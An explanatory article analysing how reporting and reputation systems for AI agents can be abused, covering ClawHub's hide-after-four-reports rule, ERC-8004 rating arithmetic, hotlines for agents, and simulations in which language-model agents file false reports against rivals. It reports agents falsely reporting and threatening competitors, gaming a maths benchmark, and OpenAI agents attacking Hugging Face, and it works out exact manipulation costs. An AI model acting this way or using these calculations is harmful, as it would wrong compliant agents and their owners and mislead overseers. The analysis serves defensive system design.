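# How reporting and reputation systems for AI agents can be turned against the agents they govern

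## How reports lead to restrictions on AI agents

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on language models, that carry out tasks with some independence, such as booking a flight, writing and running code, posting advertisements, or hiring another agent for part of a job. Many work on platforms they share with agents belonging to other people and companies. No operator can watch everything on such a platform, so operators let participants rate and report one another, as eBay and other online marketplaces have done for decades. A report (or flag) is a claim, sent to a platform or registry, that an agent has broken a rule. A reputation score is a number computed from ratings or past reports that others use to decide whether to trust the agent. After enough bad reports or ratings, the operator restricts the agent by hiding it, moving it down the rankings, suspending it, removing it,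 or revoking its credentials. Revocation means cancelling the credential or registry entry that lets the agent act or lets others find it.

All this depends on honest reporting, and participants often have reasons to be dishonest. A false report, meaning one against an agent that did not break the rule, may be a mistake. It may also come from a competitor who wants the target's customers, an organised group, one party posing as many, or someone the target recently reported.

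The simplest process has two steps, an accusation and a penalty. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated this process in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. Any report removed its target at once, and a removed agent earned nothing for the rest of the run. When half the agents were models whose fine-tuning had made them misbehave, the rule removed compliant agents nearly as fast as misbehaving ones in two of the three simulated settings. Other systems add steps between the report and the restriction. These steps can stop a false report, but each one also gives an attacker a new target.

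### The chain, link by link

A report has to name somebody, so the process starts with an identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes "identity binding", which authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a licence plate links a car to its driver. The identity need not be public; a trusted intermediary could hold it. The paper also distinguishes the underlying model from an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, memory and tools. Two instances of the same model can behave differently and may deserve different treatment. An attacker can exploit weak binding by misbehaving under someone else's name, or by aiming a report at the wrong level, so that every instance of a model is blamed for what one instance did. Where identities are free to create, the attacker can also make more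 of them (Sybil identities).

Next, someone files a report or a rating. In *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru distinguish manual feedback, such as a buyer's rating on eBay, from automatic observations, such as a computer's record that a transfer failed. An agent's report on another agent fits neither category well. Software produces it, but it may rest on a judgement, and the agent that files it may be competing with the agent it accuses. An attacker controls the content, number and timing of its own reports. Hoffman and colleagues point out that honest machines in a network can earn a low reputation, and lose service, because of temporary connection trouble. An attacker able to cause that trouble may not need to lie, because honest neighbours could report it.

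An aggregation rule then turns the reports into one score or decision. A simple rule adds 1 for each good rating and subtracts 1 for each bad one. Many systems then convert a finely graded score into a yes or no, since users find that easier to act on. As a result, a single report can push an agent just above the threshold below it, while an agent far above can receive many abusive reports without consequence. If old reports soon stop counting, an agent can cheat by alternating between good and bad behaviour. Counting them for longer is harder on newcomers and on agents that have reformed, and it lets false reports do harm for longer. Where participants share the work of calculating scores, an attacker can tamper with the calculation even if every report was accurate. A central operator prevents most such tampering by outsiders, but the system then depends on that operator being competent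 and honest.

Some systems have a verifier, which can be a person, a model or a fixed procedure, to check a report before acting on it. An attacker can try to fool the verifier with false evidence or overwhelm it with too many reports. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, a public record of incidents involving agents, uses a modest check. Each submission needs a source that the registry can fetch and that contains a sentence confirming what happened. The registry quarantines anything it cannot verify instead of counting it. This stops accusations without a source, but an attacker who can get a misleading account published elsewhere has a better chance.

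The restriction that follows need not come from a single operator. Chan and colleagues imagine using certificates to warn other agents away from an agent that lacks certain safeguards, as browsers warn users about sites without HTTPS encryption. Other agents would then refuse to deal with it, even though nobody had suspended it. They count this as an advantage, because limiting an agent's interactions also limits the harm it can do. The same warnings would be just as effective against a compliant agent if someone managed to get its certificate cancelled. At this stage, an attacker can also interfere with how scores are shared, particularly when many participants store them and pass them on. If other services have already copied a bad score, their copies may remain after the source corrects it.

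An appeal may undo a restriction, but usually after some of the harm is done. Existing plans for agents include little about appeals. Chan and colleagues describe nine kinds of infrastructure, including certification (making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent), incident reporting, and rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. None of the nine is a procedure for undoing what others have done to the agent. The paper leaves certificate revocation and recourse as open questions, and these seem to be the difficult ones. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to revoke a certificate, whether it lapses during the check or only afterwards, and whether revoking it for one instance affects other instances of the same agent. The owner also needs someone other than the issuer to complain to, because the issuer has already taken a side. Attackers benefit while these questions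 stay unsettled, because delay favours whoever got the restriction imposed.

### Channels that already exist

Several working or proposed systems include most of the steps in this chain. Agent registries are directories where people and agents look up an agent before dealing with it, and some publish feedback. For example, ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, has separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. Skill marketplaces distribute add-on instructions and tools for agents, and their listings typically have a report button. One of them, ClawHub, hides a listing once enough users have reported it.

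*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a single persistent identity for agents and for the tools, skills and services they use. A blockchain holds compact proofs of ownership, verification and past updates, while ordinary central servers hold bulky or changeable material, including the reputation data. A report that passes validation leads to the deletion of the entry. This is a much heavier penalty than it would be on a review site, because the agent's address, proven capabilities, payment wallet and commercial history are all tied to the entry. The identity is persistent to make it harder for a bad agent to shed its record and start again. Persistence would also make a wrongful deletion harder to recover from, especially since the design includes links that carry trust signals to other registries. A compliant agent's protection therefore depends almost entirely on validation,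 because a single false report that passes it is enough to have the entry deleted.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes an industry proposal named SAFE, under which member companies would send a confidential report within four business days of certain incidents, such as an AI system getting into someone else's system without authorisation. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. Members would preserve the prompts, the logs of what the agent did, and its permissions and credentials. The scheme would be hard to use for anonymous smears, because the reporters are identifiable companies with something to lose and the duty seems to fall mainly on incidents involving their own systems. However, the draft makes intent irrelevant to whether an event is reportable. If an attacker lured a well-behaved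 agent into a system that it had no permission to enter, the resulting report would be true, and a verifier would have no grounds to reject it.

Two hotlines at the open end of the range let agents report other agents. Both were new when Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) covered them in mid-September. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, built the AI Contact Hotline for agents confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Diario Popular's *Crean líneas de alerta para que los agentes de IA denuncien* explains that such agents can often fetch a web page but cannot send data in the usual way. The agent therefore writes its report into a page's address and requests that page. The AI Agent Hotline, at agenthotline.ai, serves agents with full internet access. They send a report with a standard developer's command, without needing a browser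 or an email account, and can mark it for public viewing.

Almost anyone can write to these hotlines. Greenblatt's public profile says "Don't use this if you aren't an AI", but according to Diario Popular both sites let people file reports by hand. An ordinary web request doesn't prove that its sender is an AI, let alone which AI it is or whom it acts for. Greenblatt publishes cryptographic keys that let an agent check that it is writing to Greenblatt and not to an impostor, but they don't verify anything about the agent.

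Reports to both hotlines are meant for human researchers, and neither hotline appears to trigger a restriction by itself. Someone would have to persuade whoever runs the accused agent, or the platform it works on, to act. The hotlines are therefore much less dangerous to a compliant agent than ClawHub's automatic hiding or TessIndex's deletion. The option to make a report public weakens this protection somewhat, because readers can act on an accusation before any researcher has looked into it.

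Agents have filed few reports so far. Heute's *KI-Agenten haben jetzt eine eigene Hotline* counted three, two of them about an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI Agent Hotline tries to raise the number by offering developers ready-made instructions that tell their agents to report credible signs of unauthorised access, security breaches or misused login details. It is unclear whether agents will report without being told to, and the evidence that Diario Popular gathers is mixed. In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked on 71 hard mathematics problems, and a trick for submitting answers without solving anything spread quickly among them. One agent then publicly denounced the trick, and the agents who joined its side eventually outnumbered those who had used it. But when Greenblatt and the evaluation group METR examined how OpenAI agents had attacked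 Hugging Face, they found that only five or six had considered reporting the others, and none did. If honest agents seldom report, a few dishonest ones could file most of the reports that hotlines receive.

*Les agents d'IA disposent désormais de plateformes sur lesquelles faire des dénonciations*, an article on the French technology site Developpez, warns that a malicious or faulty AI could flood a hotline with false reports, paralysing legitimate systems or misleading researchers. It cites no case of this happening.

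### Counting the wrongly restricted

Two rates describe how well a reporting system distinguishes rule-breaking agents from compliant ones. The true positive rate is the share of rule-breaking agents that the system restricts, and the false positive rate is the share of compliant agents that it restricts. Suppose a marketplace lists 1,000 agents, of which 50 break a rule and 950 comply, and that in one month the system restricts 40 of the 50 and 19 of the 950. The true positive rate is 40/50, or 80%, and the false positive rate is 19/950, or 2%. Even at that low false positive rate, 19 of the 59 restricted agents, about one in three, did nothing wrong, because compliant agents far outnumber rule-breaking ones.

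Now suppose some owners falsely report their rivals and get another 76 compliant agents restricted. The false positive rate rises to 95/950, or 10%, and seven in ten restricted agents are innocent. The true positive rate is still 80%, so an operator who tracks only how many rule-breakers it catches would not notice the change. An operator who tracks the total number of restrictions would see that number more than double and might think enforcement had improved.

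A false report becomes a false positive only if it leads to a restriction, and most defences try to prevent that restriction. Ye and Steinhardt judge their mechanisms by how quickly each removes bad agents and good ones. Their main experiments use populations that are half good and half bad. With 500 agents of each kind, removing 80% of the bad agents and 2% of the good ones would mean 400 deserved removals and 10 undeserved ones. The share of good agents among those removed in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to a marketplace where nearly all agents comply.

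### Kinds of attack

Researchers were classifying attacks on reputation systems long before language-model agents existed. Hoffman and colleagues surveyed reputation systems in online auctions and peer-to-peer networks, where computers trade files or services directly with each other, and divided the attacks into five classes. Four attacks matter most for agents: competitive false reporting (deliberately false reports meant to win a rival's customers, rank or resources), coordinated bombing with reports or ratings, the use of Sybil identities, and retaliation (harming or threatening to harm a party because it reported or rated someone).

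| Class in the survey | What the attacker does | Where the attacks on agents fit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | Raises its own score with false praise | A side use of Sybil identities |
| Whitewashing | Escapes a bad record, for instance by starting again under a clean identity | A way back for an exposed false reporter |
| Slander | Lowers another party's score with false information | Competitive false reporting; retaliation by report or rating |
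| Orchestrated attack | Combines several parties or several of the other methods | Flag bombing and review bombing |
| Denial of service | Stops the system from calculating or circulating scores, or gets a victim shut out | Flag bombing that swamps the reviewers |

Some abuses don't fit the survey's categories neatly. Sybil identities are a tool more than a class of attack, since their owner can use them to praise itself, slander a rival, or make one complainant look like a crowd. Retaliation fits worst because the survey sorts attacks by their effect on the reputation system, while retaliation is defined by its motive. A revenge report can look identical to a competitor's, and some retaliation never affects a score, as when an agent's owner threatens a reporter privately.

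Hoffman and colleagues note that an attacker cannot lower anyone else's score in a system that accepts only positive feedback, which makes this design immune to slander. But it also prevents honest participants from complaining about a cheat who is promoting itself. A reporting channel cannot use this design, since it exists to receive complaints. It has to accept negative claims from parties it may know little about, and then find some way to tell which are true.

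### What the attacker is after

An attacker's most obvious aim is to have a rival removed, and removal is most valuable when agents compete for a fixed total reward. Ye and Steinhardt limited the total reward in their simulated environments, so one agent's gain comes at the expense of others. In one environment, marketing agents compete for the votes of 64 simulated users, and removing a rival leaves its votes for the rest. Attackers often don't need permanent removal, though. If a contract goes to whichever agents are available on Friday, a suspension from Thursday to Monday is enough to exclude a rival, even if the platform later admits the suspension was a mistake. The report only has to be acted on before an appeal can reverse the suspension.

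Lowering an agent's rank is easier still, because the attacker does not have to push it over any threshold for removal. The owner may also never find out, since a drop from third place to twelfth is less noticeable than a suspension and harder to connect with a few bad ratings from strangers.

Other attackers mainly try to influence who reports. A rule-breaking agent may try to deter the agents around it from reporting by teaching them that it brings trouble. Ye and Steinhardt observed rare cases in which badly behaved agents used their messaging tools to threaten competitors, as well as attempts to enlist other agents in filing reports. The Developpez article suggests that rogue agents might also learn to recognise requests to a hotline and block their peers from making them.

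The last aim is to discredit the reporting channel itself. Someone who expects accurate reports against them can submit so many worthless ones that the readers fall behind or stop believing what they read. If checks are slow or expensive, this can work even against a verifier that correctly rejects every false report, because it still has to check each one.

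## How many reports it takes to sink a score or hide a listing

Whether an attacker needs one false report or several hundred to get a target restricted depends mostly on how the system combines reports. If that rule is public, the attacker can work out the number in advance. Even for the same target, the number varies a lot depending on whether the system uses a count of reports, a mean or a median.

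### Counting to four

In early 2026, anyone whose account on the code-sharing site GitHub was at least a week old could upload a skill to ClawHub, the marketplace for the AI assistant OpenClaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the firm Koi Security audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 told users to install a supposed prerequisite that was really a program for stealing data. In response, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a feature that let signed-in users report a skill.

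The fullest account of the rule is OpenClaw's *ClawHub* (2026), a documentation page that survives in a mirrored copy dated 2 February. Reporters had to give a reason, which the site recorded, and each could have up to 20 active reports. ClawHub hid any skill with "more than 3 unique reports" by default. Moderators could unhide skills and ban people who abused reporting. The Hacker News quoted both numbers from the documentation.

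Hiding a skill took more than three unique reports, so four accounts were enough if "unique" means that the reports come from different users, which is the natural reading. With 20 active reports each, those four accounts could hide 20 skills at once. Each extra account would add 20 reports, enough to hide five more, so hiding all 2,857 skills in Koi's audit would have taken 572 accounts. The one-week age requirement may not have slowed an attacker down, because according to the page it applied to publishing, and reporters only had to be signed in.

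Without the limit of 20, the same four accounts could have hidden the whole catalogue. The page doesn't define when a report stops being active, so it's unclear how much the limit helped. If a report stops counting toward the limit once a moderator has dealt with it, the four accounts could have moved on to another 20 skills, unless the moderator also banned them.

A fixed count also doesn't account for how many people use the skill without complaint. Suppose one user in 10,000 reports a harmless skill by mistake. A skill with 100,000 users would collect about ten mistaken reports and be hidden without any attacker, while a malicious skill with 30 users might never reach four. The rule is hardest on popular listings, which are also the ones a competitor would most like to remove. An operator could instead set the threshold as a share of users, but then a malicious publisher could protect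 its skill by faking downloads.

A low threshold is still defensible in ClawHub's situation. About 12% of the audited skills were malicious, and each additional installation of one could lead to someone's passwords being stolen. A moderator can restore a wrongly hidden skill but can't recover stolen data.

It is unclear whether the rule still applies. Neither OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, as it stood in late November 2026, nor its *Security + Moderation*, another version of the documentation, gives a number of reports that hides a listing. SkillsMP, a directory of skills, lists a tool that lets ClawHub staff review reports individually and hide a skill after confirming one. But staff review can exist alongside automatic hiding, and OpenClaw may have changed the threshold or stopped publishing it rather than dropped the rule. Keeping the threshold secret would help only a little,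 because an attacker could add reports to one listing until it vanished and count them.

The November page does describe one automatic process for acting against publishers. ClawHub checks daily for signs of abuse and can automatically warn a publisher who reaches a "potential-ban threshold". If the publisher is still at that threshold at the next eligible scan after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may automatically act against the account. The page doesn't say whether user reports count towards the threshold. If they do, false reports could do a publisher much more harm than the loss of a single listing.

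### One rating against fifteen hundred

Although averages count good ratings, a long record of them doesn't protect an agent in ERC-8004, the agent registry standard on Ethereum. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two compatible blockchains, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the standard's launch in late January to 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

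Any blockchain address can rate any agent, except the addresses of the agent's owner and authorised operators. The rater needs no stake and no proof of having dealt with the agent, and pays only the network's transaction fee. The registry stores a number, the position of its decimal point, two free-text tags such as "uptime", and a flag that shows whether the rater has withdrawn the rating. The number can be almost anything between −10<sup>38</sup> and 10<sup>38</sup>. The range is deliberately wide because developers use the same field for ratings, response times in milliseconds and revenue in dollars.

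The registry doesn't keep an official score. Anyone who wants a score calls the getSummary function with a list of raters and, optionally, a tag. The function returns the mean of the matching ratings, excluding any the raters have withdrawn.

Earlier drafts of *ERC-8004* had two restrictions on feedback that the deployed version lacks. In De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis's draft (2025), each agent authorised a customer to give feedback when it accepted the customer's task. Another draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, combined such an authorisation with a limit on scores to between 0 and 100. With both restrictions, a competitor would have had to hire its rival before rating it, and could not have submitted a number far outside that range. However, an agent planning to cheat a customer could try to avoid authorising that customer's feedback.

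Xiong and colleagues show what follows from an open number and a plain mean. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, the ratings add up to nm. One more rating, v, makes the new mean (nm + v)/(n + 1). To bring the mean to a target T, the attacker sets that expression equal to T and solves for v:

v* = (n + 1)T − nm

The agent with the most ratings in the paper's data had 1,552, averaging 99.9. An attacker could bring that average to 0 with a single rating of v* = 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9, or about −155,000. This is a calculation on a real agent's record, and the paper doesn't report that anyone did it. An attacker who wanted to be less obvious could bring the average to 89, just below a threshold of 90, with a rating of about −16,800.

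Additional honest ratings normally dilute a bad one, but here the attacker can offset them by entering a larger number, at no extra cost. An agent would need more than 10<sup>37</sup> ratings, far more than it could ever collect, before a ten-point drop required a value above the contract's limit.

The target can't delete the hostile rating. Only the address that submitted it can withdraw it, according to Quicknode (2026), which runs a site for browsing the registry. The attacker could withdraw it after a contract had gone to another agent, and the mean would recover. The withdrawn rating would remain visible, which would help an investigator, but the target would already have lost the work. A friend of the target could also use the same formula to push the score back up, so in effect whoever rates last sets the score.

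An obvious fix is to ignore values outside the usual range. Quicknode's own score excludes values below 0 or above 100 and counts only ratings with approved tags. Doing this in every application takes some care, because most out-of-range values in the registry are legitimate. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were tagged as revenue.

Even scores under a single tag can use different scales. On Ethereum, raters used the "review" tag for scores out of 5 and scores out of 100, so an honest high rating can lower an agent's average, as an attack would. If nine customers have given an agent an average of 95 out of 100 and a tenth gives it 5 out of 5, the mean falls to 86.

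### Ratings between 0 and 100

Once a registry limits ratings to 0–100, the worst that an attacker can send is a zero, and it may take several. Adding k zeros leaves the total at nm but spreads it over n + k ratings. The mean reaches T or less when nm/(n + k) ≤ T, so the attacker needs

k = n(m − T)/T, rounded up.

For an agent with 20 ratings averaging 95, on a platform that recommends only agents above 90, the formula gives 20 × 5/90, or 1.1, which rounds up to two ratings of zero. The first would lower the average to 90.5, which is still high enough for a recommendation, and the second would lower it to 86.4.

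Limits on rating values therefore let honest ratings protect an agent's score again, because the number of zeros needed to lower the mean by a given amount grows in proportion to n. This protection is much stronger against a large drop than a small one. Halving any mean takes as many zeros as there are existing ratings, while pushing a highly rated agent just below a threshold takes very few. The table applies each rule to an agent whose honest ratings are all 95.

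| Rule and result | 5 honest ratings | 20 honest ratings | 200 honest ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing hidden after more than three reports | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean with open values, any target | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of values from 0 to 100, down to 90 or less | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Mean of values from 0 to 100, down to 50 or less | 5 | 18 | 180 |
| Median, down to 90 or less | 5 | 20 | 200 |

The left-hand column applies to most agents now in the registry. Rated agents averaged 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 6.8 on BSC and 4.3 on Base.

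Xiong and colleagues measured the opposite attack, in which someone adds perfect ratings to lift a score over a threshold. With values capped at 100 and a threshold of 90, the median agent on each chain needed one such rating, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. Even with a threshold of 95, more than 60% needed five or fewer.

Sinking a good agent's score is usually easier than raising a mediocre one's. If an agent has 20 ratings averaging 85, it takes ten perfect scores to raise the average to 90. If the average is 95, two zeros bring it below 90, because a zero is 90 points below that threshold while a perfect score is only ten above it. When most agents score near the top of the scale, setting a high threshold for quality also makes false complaints more powerful.

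### What a median would change

The median is the middle rating when all ratings are sorted, so it depends on how many ratings lie on each side, not on how extreme they are. If 20 customers have each given an agent 95, adding 19 zeros leaves the median at 95. A twentieth zero lowers it to 47.5, the average of 0 and 95, and a twenty-first lowers it to 0. An attacker therefore needs about as many bad ratings as there are good ones, and submitting −155,000 instead of 0 doesn't reduce that number.

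A statistic's breakdown point is the share of bad data needed to push it arbitrarily far. It is about 50% for the median, but effectively zero for a mean of values with no upper or lower limit, because one rating is enough however many honest ones there are. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry use a median or a trimmed mean, which discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings before averaging, and that it limit values to a range declared for each tag and cap how much one rater can contribute. The cap matters because, on Base, one rater had submitted 1,181 ratings of a single agent. They have not implemented or tested these changes.

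The median has two weaknesses that the 50% figure doesn't reflect. It protects an agent with two ratings against only one or two hostile ones. A single rating can also move it sharply when customers disagree. If ten customers give an agent 100 and ten give it 60, the median is 80, and one zero lowers it to 60, while the mean falls only from 80 to about 76.

The more serious drawback of a median is that it filters out reports from an honest minority as readily as those from a dishonest one. An agent that serves 18 customers perfectly and robs two would have a mean score of 90 and a median of 100. A trimmed mean could discard the same two complaints. Neither should be the only test of whether an agent has broken a rule, because a rule-breaking agent may have few victims. They make more sense for ranking agents by ordinary quality, while serious accusations go to a verifier.

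### The price of a rating

The median fee for submitting one rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. If rating values are unlimited, one rating is enough to sink an agent, so the attack costs no more than that fee. If values are limited, lowering the average of the agent with 1,552 ratings from 99.9 to 90 would take 171 zeros, which would cost about 46 cents at Base's median fee and $9.41 at Ethereum's. If the score were the median rating instead of the average, the attack would take roughly 1,550 hostile ratings, or about $4 on Base. Changing the formula makes the attack harder to hide, but it remains cheap at these fees.

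To estimate what an attacker might gain, Xiong and colleagues looked at x402 payments to agents on Base. The x402 system lets software pay for web services automatically. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median was 259 times the cost of a rating.

This ratio is a little misleading about how tempting an attack is. It compares the attack's cost with everything the target received, while a competitor would gain only the customers who switched to it. Even an attacker who captured all of the median agent's recorded business would have made 70 cents. But the income estimate leaves out payments to wallets shared by several agents and payments that passed through escrow, so some agents earned more than it shows. The typical target was probably not worth much effort in May 2026, but the fee doesn't rise with the target's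 income, so an attack becomes more attractive as agents handle more money.

The study doesn't measure whether agents with lower scores lose customers. It does suggest that damage to a score may stay on one blockchain. For 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, the two scores showed no significant correlation, because each chain records its ratings separately. A service that combined ratings from both chains would also import the hostile ones.

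### Can callers filter out hostile ratings?

The standard's designers can reasonably reply that nobody should use the unfiltered mean. CryptoSlate describes the registry as a shared record that marketplaces, insurers and auditors can use to compute their own measures of trust. The specification warns that summaries are open to Sybil attacks and spam unless callers choose which raters to include, and it requires them to supply a list of raters. The documentation for one software kit, Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.4.0*, also states that this list must not be empty.

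Requiring callers to list the raters they want counted works well for a caller who already knows whom to trust. A marketplace could count ratings only from its own paying customers, which would exclude a stranger's rating of −155,000. But the rule doesn't require callers to choose those raters carefully. The registry will supply the addresses of everyone who has rated an agent, so a careless caller can pass them all back and get the unfiltered mean.

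Xiong and colleagues test the reply by asking whether a caller without such inside knowledge has any information to filter ratings by. Choosing a single tag doesn't guarantee comparable ratings, because people use the same tag with different scales. Filtering for evidence of a real transaction doesn't help either, because nearly all ratings lack it. The separate services that were supposed to rate the raters had not yet emerged. The contract blocks owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a new wallet.

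They then tried their own filter, which traced each rater's wallet back to the wallet that first funded it and treated raters with a common source as a possible coordinated group. This flagged more than half of the raters on every chain. After they removed those raters' ratings and recalculated the scores, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BSC and 86.8% on Base had no usable ratings left, and therefore no score.

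The method may remove too much, because an exchange or a platform that funds its customers' wallets could make unrelated people look like a group. The result also doesn't show how many ratings were attempts to harm a rival, and much of the activity looked like automated rating of many agents in turn. Still, the result is a serious problem for the designers' reply. The registry exists to help strangers decide whether to deal with each other, and on two of the three chains a cautious stranger would have no score for most rated agents.

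Filtering also gives more weight to each rater who remains. Suppose a caller counts only the ten of an agent's 1,552 ratings that come from customers it trusts, and those average 95. If values are limited to 0–100, one more rating of zero from a trusted customer would lower the mean to 86.4, but would barely have moved the average of all 1,552. Without limits on values, one trusted customer could still set the score to any number. An attacker would then need to get only one wallet onto the trusted list, perhaps by first buying a few cheap services and rating them honestly.

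## False reports filed by competitors

A false report can cost less than a cent and still not be worth filing. A competitor has to weigh the cost of filing, and any penalty if a verifier rejects the report, against the business it would win with its rival gone. Let q be the chance that the report leads to a restriction, G the gain from the rival's absence, c the cost of filing and P the penalty for a rejected report. On average, a false report pays when

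qG > c + (1 − q)P

or, solving for q, when the chance of success is greater than (c + P)/(G + P).

Suppose a competitor would gain $200 from a rival agent's absence and filing a false report costs $1. If rejected reports carry no penalty, filing is profitable on average when the chance of success is above 1/200, or 0.5%. A $50 penalty for rejected reports raises that threshold to 51/250, or about 20%. When filing costs little and rejection carries no penalty, a competitor therefore has a reason to keep filing false reports even if the verifier catches 99 in 100.

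The formula simplifies by treating every failed report as rejected, although some will sit unread, in which case the reporter loses only c. It also assumes that reporters weigh losses against gains, which language models seem to do rather loosely.

### What a rival's absence is worth

G is large when a rival's customers can easily switch, and largest when most of them would switch to the reporter. Suppose n equally attractive agents share a fixed total reward V. Each receives V/n, and once one of them disappears, each survivor receives V/(n − 1). The reporter's gain is the difference:

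V/(n − 1) − V/n = V/(n(n − 1))

If 16 agents split 64 votes equally each round, each gets 4, and removing one rival raises that to about 4.27. If 64 agents split them, removing one raises each survivor's share from 1 vote to about 1.016. The gain shrinks quickly as the market grows because most of the removed agent's votes go to survivors who did nothing to remove it. But real agents rarely compete equally with all their rivals. If two agents do the same job for the same kind of customer, removing one may give the other most of its business, even in a very large market.

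An agent sometimes benefits from the presence of an apparent rival. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, point out that two books on the same subject may be complements, in which case neither author gains much by disparaging the other. Similarly, an agent that sells travel insurance would lose business if a booking agent that sends it customers disappeared.

A shared resource also affects which competitors an agent gains most by reporting. In the fishery that Ye and Steinhardt simulated, a lake holds up to 3,000 fish. If F fish remain after a round's harvest, 0.3F(1 − F/3,000) new ones appear. This regrowth peaks at 225 fish, when 1,500 remain, so 20 agents could take about 11 each indefinitely. But each agent may take up to 100. Removing an agent that keeps to 11 frees 11 fish a round for the other 19, while removing one that takes 100 frees 100 and may prevent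 a collapse that would end everyone's income. Even a purely selfish agent should therefore prefer to report the overfishers, and those reports would be true.

### Three simulated markets

Ye and Steinhardt's experiment is the most direct test of whether language-model agents file false reports against rivals. It used the fishery, a marketing setting and a chatbot setting. In the marketing setting, each agent wrote a public post for an assigned product every round, and each of the 64 simulated users voted for one post or abstained. In the chatbot setting, random pairs of agents answered the same request, five simulated users voted, and the winner earned one point. The marketing and chatbot runs had 16, 32 or 64 agents, and the fishery had between 4 and 20. Runs had equal numbers of good and bad agents and lasted up to 15 rounds. Ye and Steinhardt repeated each run with eight random seeds.

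Every agent received a set of rules adapted from Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies or a United Nations code on fishing. It was told that reporting violations was every agent's responsibility and warned that a report might get the target banned. In each round it could report as many others as it liked, giving a reason each time. Agents could see who had just been banned, but not who had reported them. In the inequality, c was close to zero, P was zero, and q was 1 because any report removed its target. A false report was therefore worth filing whenever the rival's absence brought any real gain.

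The researchers made bad agents in two ways. First, they fine-tuned a Qwen3 model, meaning they trained it further, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulated markets. The matching good agents had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code, so the content of the examples should account for any difference between them. Second, they gave agents hostile instructions in their prompts. The mildest prompt told the agent to win at all costs and disregard ethics. Another hinted that it could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and the most explicit told it to do so by filing reports.

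In the marketing and chatbot settings, false reports made up a much larger share of the reports from the fine-tuned bad agents than of those from their good counterparts. The paper shows these rates only in charts, but it gives a score for how well the remove-on-report rule distinguished rule-breaking agents from compliant ones. To calculate it, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the rounds passed, then divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than random removal, and a score below 1 means it tended to remove compliant agents at a higher rate than rule-breaking ones.

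| How the bad agents were made | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on unrelated bad data | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Prompt to win at all costs | 1.97 | 2.18 | 0.81 |
| Prompt hinting at abuse of enforcement | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Prompt to file reports against rivals | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

In five of the twelve cases, the rule did worse than a lottery. The fishery with agents prompted to win at all costs collapsed within three rounds because false reports removed most of the agents before overfishing could have much effect. With fine-tuned agents, the rule worked fairly well in the fishery but was nearly useless among the chatbots.

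These scores depend on another language model, GPT-5 mini, which judged who had broken a rule. When Ye and Steinhardt compared it with a stronger judge, the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents. In the remaining cases, GPT-5 mini had usually missed a violation. Of 389 chatbots that it had cleared, the stronger judge considered 110 guilty, so some of the reports that the study counts as false were probably accurate. This casts more doubt on the exact rates than on the gap between good and bad reporters, since the same judge assessed both.

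The scoring may also make the rule look worse than it was. An agent counts as compliant if the judge found no violation during the run, and an agent removed in the second round had little time to commit one. Some of the "compliant" agents that the rule removed early would probably have committed violations later.

### What the agents wrote about their reports

The agents wrote out their reasoning before acting, so the researchers could look for motives. They used a model to find which of 896 transcripts from the marketing setting showed an agent linking a report to an advantage over rivals. Fine-tuned bad agents made this link far more often than good ones. One planned to report any agent with a similar product. Another chose its target because a post about a speaker might be drawing customers away. A third wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition". G should be largest for close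 substitutes like these targets.

An agent can act on a motive without writing it down, so the transcripts may understate how common such reasoning was. However, the explicit abuse category also includes true reports. If an agent noticed a real violation and added that a ban would reduce competition, the transcript still counted as explicit abuse. A competitor's motive is therefore poor evidence that its report is false. Competitors watch each other closely and may be the first to notice real misconduct, so a platform that ignored every report from a rival would lose some of its best reports.

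### Why the fishery was different

In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents mostly reported truthfully. Ye and Steinhardt take this as a sign that false reporting in the other settings was strategic. Marketing agents and chatbots can attract users whether or not they follow the rules, so removing any of them helps the rest. In the fishery, by contrast, the agents that most threatened everyone's catch were also breaking the rules.

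This explanation fits the incentive, but there are others. Each fisher could see what the others had harvested, so overfishing was easy to notice. A marketing agent saw only the 4, 8 or 16 most popular posts and had to judge whether a product claim was deceptive, so even an agent trying to report honestly would make more mistakes. Violations were also more common in the fishery. In the transcripts used to check the judge, the judge flagged 55% of the fishers and only 31% of the marketing agents, so even random reports would have been accurate more often in the fishery. But the judge also flagged 56% of the chatbots, and reports in that setting were still much less truthful than in the fishery.

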